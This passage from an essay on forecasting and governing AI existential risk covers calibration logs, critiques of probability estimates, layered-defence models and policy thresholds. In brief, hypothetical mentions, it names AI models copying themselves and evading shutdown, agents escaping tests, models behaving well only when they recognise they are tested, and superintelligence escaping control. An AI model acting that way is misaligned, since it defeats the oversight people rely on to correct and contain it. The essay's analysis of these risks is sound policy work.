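| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
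|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators find that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown | 30% | 7% | 2.7% |
| Safety training that worked on one generation of models fails on the next | 40% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Another AI agent escapes from a test without doing serious harm | 95% | 4.05% | 3.05% |

Each row averages 4%, apart from rounding. The third event is so likely that it should hardly affect the estimate, even if it makes dramatic headlines, but two years without one would be surprising. The same underlying problem could cause both of the first two events, so if both happen, the forecaster should not add the two increases. With a separate entry for the combination, the forecaster won't have to improvise later.

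The entries need enough detail for a stranger to decide whether the event has happened. "AI becomes more deceptive" is too vague. A better entry would name the test, the organisation that runs it and the score that would count as the event happening.

A single figure also doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. The forecaster can add a range, such as 1% to 10%, but should state what the range means. One testable definition is a 90% chance that the estimate will still be inside the range after another year of study and news. Forecasters who do this for twenty risks should expect about two of the estimates to be outside their ranges a year later. If eight are, the ranges were too narrow. A reasonable way to choose the limits is to change the weakest assumption in a chain of premises and see how far the final estimate moves.

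The last habit is to log every revision with its date, the old and new figures, and the reason. Memory is unreliable because people who change their minds tend to remember half expecting the news. With a log, forecasters can also run two checks without waiting for a catastrophe.

Forecasters can check their estimates for drift. The estimates they might hold later should average out to the present one, so revisions should not add up to a large movement in one direction year after year. The size of the revisions matters more than their number, because an estimate of a rare danger should normally fall a little in quiet periods and occasionally jump. But if someone has moved from 4% to 6%, then 9%, then 13%, each time because AI progressed faster than expected, the next estimate should already allow for being surprised again.

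The other check is for overreaction. The averaging rule also limits how much a forecaster should expect an estimate to move in total. If the first estimate is p, the expected sum of the squared changes is at most p(1 − p). For 4%, the limit is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. A forecaster who goes from 4% to 14% and back twice has made four changes of ten percentage points, whose squares add up to 0.04. That is more movement than the forecaster should have expected between the first estimate and the year 2100. An exceptional run of news could justify it, but the log should then give strong evidence for each of the four changes.

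## Acting on an estimate that cannot be checked

A forecaster can keep a careful log for years and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred without anyone knowing. Such an error does little harm while the estimate is a private opinion, but it matters more when a government cites the estimate as a reason to stop a company from releasing an AI model.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. They can count similar cases, as car insurers do, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can also deduce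 a probability from a reliable theory, which works for asteroids because they obey known physics. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a general AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, which is shaky and doesn't address whether people would stay in control. Finally, forecasters can ask to be trusted because of their track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no existing record is relevant to extinction.

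They also make an argument about legitimacy. Officials who restrict what others may do should be able to explain why, which people who publish odds on a horse race don't have to do. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned AI models that anyone can download, for example, the people who benefit from those models would lose those benefits to prevent a speculative harm.

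Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

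- It is precautionary, so it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention, and a licensing system that lets governments decide which models companies may release as a severe one. They also doubt that severe restrictions would work. Controls on nuclear weapons succeeded partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions might therefore gain a few months, and governments would need more and more power to maintain them.

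Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and experts could use AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. These measures would help against criminals, whichever model they used. They would also obstruct an AI that acted on its own, but perhaps not one far more capable than the defenders.

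### Why doubt is not reassurance

In the reply mentioned earlier, Hickman points out that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. One reader of their essay asked how they could know this at all if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, but it does not affect their argument about legitimacy.

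Hickman's example of useful forecasting about a unique event is the prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. However, those forecasters could follow troop movements and expected an answer within months. Nobody forecasting extinction has either advantage.

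Another of her examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in 1,000 risk already makes the total risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated estimate. The sceptic would not have discovered the inconsistency by saying only that the risk was "very unlikely".

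Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* attacks a cruder form of doubt, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of this fallacy for writing that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander asks what people would do if astronomers saw an alien ship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. There would be no base rate, but few people would conclude that the ship was safe.

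He also shows how easy it is to choose a reference class that gives the answer one wants. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who announces an alien landing without evidence. That warrants less concern than Alexander's story, in which the ship is already visible. AI looks more like Alexander's case because companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people, though nobody knows what those systems would do. Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy themselves, since they want governments to act. But a policy of leaving AI development unrestricted also depends on the risk being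 tolerably low.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously. Price therefore places the burden of proof on those who dismiss existential risk, asking them to show that they could hardly be wrong, while Narayanan and Kapoor want those who favour restrictions to justify their estimates. Both demands can be reasonable, because a 1% chance of extinction may be ample reason to study a danger but too little to justify a ban. The argument about legitimacy also applies, however, to imposing the risk. If a company exposes everyone to a chance of extinction, people could reasonably ask it to justify doing so.

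Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This limit is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows whether the equivalent of a flight is a new model, a year of development or a century of it.

### A tiny risk and a fallible argument

Someone might hope to settle the matter with a calculation that puts the risk far below any reasonable limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a calculation proves less than it seems to. Its result holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the overall risk has two parts:

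overall risk = chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed

Suppose that a model gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, and that one in 1,000 such models has a serious flaw. The chance that the model is sound and the catastrophe happens is then almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that the model is flawed and the catastrophe happens depends on the risk if the model is flawed, which the model does not provide.

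| Risk if the model is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Certain catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row, where the overall risk is a thousand times the model's figure and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the chance of a flaw really is one in 1,000, the overall risk cannot be much above one in 1,000, but it could be as low as about one in a billion, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. That upper limit is only as reliable as the estimate of how many models are flawed. If one in ten is flawed, the overall risk could be as high as 10%.

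Serious flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

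Particle colliders are the closest comparison to existential risk. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

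Ord and colleagues cite the New York collider's safety case as flawed because it ignored the anthropic shadow until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it. If Thomas is right that survivors don't need to correct for this, the correction was the mistake. Either way, capable people made an error about a very small risk, and others took years to notice it.

A flaw in the argument for a moderate estimate, such as 10%, could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. An estimate of one in a billion is different, because almost any other figure would be higher. By the same reasoning, the possibility of error should lower an estimate close to certainty. Suppose an argument implies a 99% risk of doom but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The overall risk is then about 72%. The possibility of error therefore counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's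 near-certainty as well as against confident dismissals.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used two such arguments, but nobody has a comparable pair about AI. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that even if they did not, the survival of dense stars under cosmic rays shows that the black holes would be harmless.

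### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk from AI by asking how humanity might survive it. They describe four layers of protection:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would do so.

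Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. If the layers are independent and equally reliable, the risk is the chance that a given layer fails, raised to the fourth power. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their results are not comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all four fail |
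|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 90% | 66% |

If two people's estimates of the chance that each of the four layers fails differ by a factor of nine, their estimates of the overall risk will differ by a factor of 6,561. Even raising the chance for each layer from 40% to 60% multiplies the risk by about five. New evidence about one layer has a smaller effect. Someone who began with 50% for each layer and now thinks the first is certain to fail should double the overall estimate, from 6.25% to 12.5%.

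Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk below 5% requires a good deal of optimism. If AI has a 20% chance of becoming extremely powerful, the third and fourth layers together must have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity to keep the risk that low. The arithmetic is right, but the case that 75% is too optimistic depends on their separate arguments about how hard it is to align and oversee AI.

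Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers are linked. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. Suppose that half the ways in which oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises by half:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

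If a third of the ways depend on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%. Cappelen and colleagues already defined each probability as conditional on the earlier failures, so their formula allows for these dependencies. Grossi argues that 50% is too generous for the last layer, even for someone who starts with no opinion.

An attempt to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research, but that someone eventually builds a powerful system anyway. The methods for overseeing it might then be out of date because research on them had stopped too.

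### Risk and uncertainty

Grossi's more basic objection uses a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. A roulette player faces risk, but anyone estimating the chance of surviving powerful AI faces uncertainty, partly because the list of layers may be incomplete. A fifth layer that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of working, would halve the estimated chance that every layer fails, from 6.25% to 3.1%. Four such extra layers would reduce it to 0.4%. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing among these figures, or even for giving a range.

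Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept, in a reply to another critic, Leonard Dung, that their method gives an upper bound because it may leave out ways of surviving, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a better party. If the friend does stay away, the list will probably include the reason. But people know from experience why guests stay away from parties, whereas nobody has lived alongside extremely powerful AI.

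Anyone can estimate how likely a catastrophe is despite uncertainty, and a government has to choose a policy even if it refuses to make an estimate. But uncertainty makes it unwise to adopt a policy that is best if the probability is 6% and disastrous if it is 1% or 20%.

### A threshold instead of a number

Many decisions do not require a precise probability, only a judgement about whether it lies above or below the point at which the best choice changes. If people weigh costs against expected harm, that point is:

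threshold = cost of the policy / (share of the risk it removes × harm of the catastrophe)

Suppose governments are considering two policies on AI. They value each of the eight billion people alive at $1 million and ignore future generations, so extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Policy | Total cost | Share of extinction risk removed | Threshold |
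|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and incident reporting | $100 billion | 5% | 0.025% |
| A long halt to the most advanced AI | $50 trillion | 50% | 1.25% |

The threshold for the audits is one in 4,000, which is $100 billion divided by 5% of $8,000 trillion. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament are both well above that threshold, so the two groups could support audits without settling their dispute, but they would disagree about the halt. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would reject both policies.

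The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of how much risk the policy removes. If audits removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 5%, their threshold would also be 1.25%. If a halt made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect restrictions would, no estimate of the risk could justify it on these grounds. Another reader of their 2024 essay pointed out that the share removed is hard even to define. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work.

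The method also breaks down if the harm has no limit. Some people value all the lives that might ever exist so highly that the threshold is practically zero, and any policy with the slightest chance of helping seems justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply works for a forecaster who says 3%, but not for one who says one in a billion and justifies the policy by the number of future lives at stake.

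Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, Ord and colleagues applied a risk threshold to it. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without disaster, which was very likely whether or not they were right.

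### Policies that suit a range of estimates

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They list several that should help whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, compulsory reporting of harmful events and more technical expertise in government. Some of these would also produce the incident records that forecasters lack.

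GO-Science, the British government's science office, has tried a similar approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* describes several possible futures without predicting any of them, so that departments can check how their policies would fare in each.

A compromise is not always available. If people remain in control of AI, releasing powerful models for anyone to download would help by spreading expertise and preventing a few companies from gaining too much power. If a superintelligence could escape control, the same releases would make it harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict, yet recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and prepare to change course. That advice makes sense only if they think uncontrollable AI is fairly unlikely, at least in the near future, so they rely on an estimate without giving a number.

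The 2024 essay's test, that policies be helpful "even if the risk is negligible", also needs a second condition. One reader replied that they should also be helpful if the risk is high. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, objects for this reason to setting aside a category of "speculative" risks. Reporting rules easily meet the first condition. If the risk is 20%, they would still be worth having, but far from enough.

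### The price of waiting

Governments could also put off the costly decisions until they know more. Waiting is worthwhile if the new information might change the decision and not too much of the risk falls within the waiting period.

Suppose a strict rule costs 10 units and would fully prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Adopting the rule now costs 10, and never adopting it has an expected cost of 20. A two-year study would reveal whether the danger is real, and the government would adopt the rule only if it is. If a tenth of the danger falls within those two years, waiting has an expected cost of:

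0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10) = 3.8

Waiting is then the best choice. If half of the danger falls within the two years, the expected loss from waiting is 11, and the government should act at once. The two choices are equal when 44% of the danger comes before the study ends. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, that threshold is only 4%, so for extinction even a short delay would need a strong justification.

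The calculation assumes that the study will give a clear answer. Evidence about AI may be less conclusive, especially if models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. The calculation also assumes that the government can bring in the rule immediately. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it takes three years to train inspectors, a government that waits two years for a study before starting leaves people unprotected for five years. Training the inspectors during the study could cut this to three.

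Researchers disagree about how much danger falls within the waiting period. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, and undoing the controls took court rulings and executive action. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that powers over AI would likewise keep growing with each new model.

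A government could partly address both concerns by passing a licensing law that takes effect only if a specified condition is met, for example if independent evaluators find that a model can copy itself and evade shutdown. The law could expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. Companies would know in advance what would trigger the restrictions. Officials would have to agree on the test, but not on a probability of extinction.
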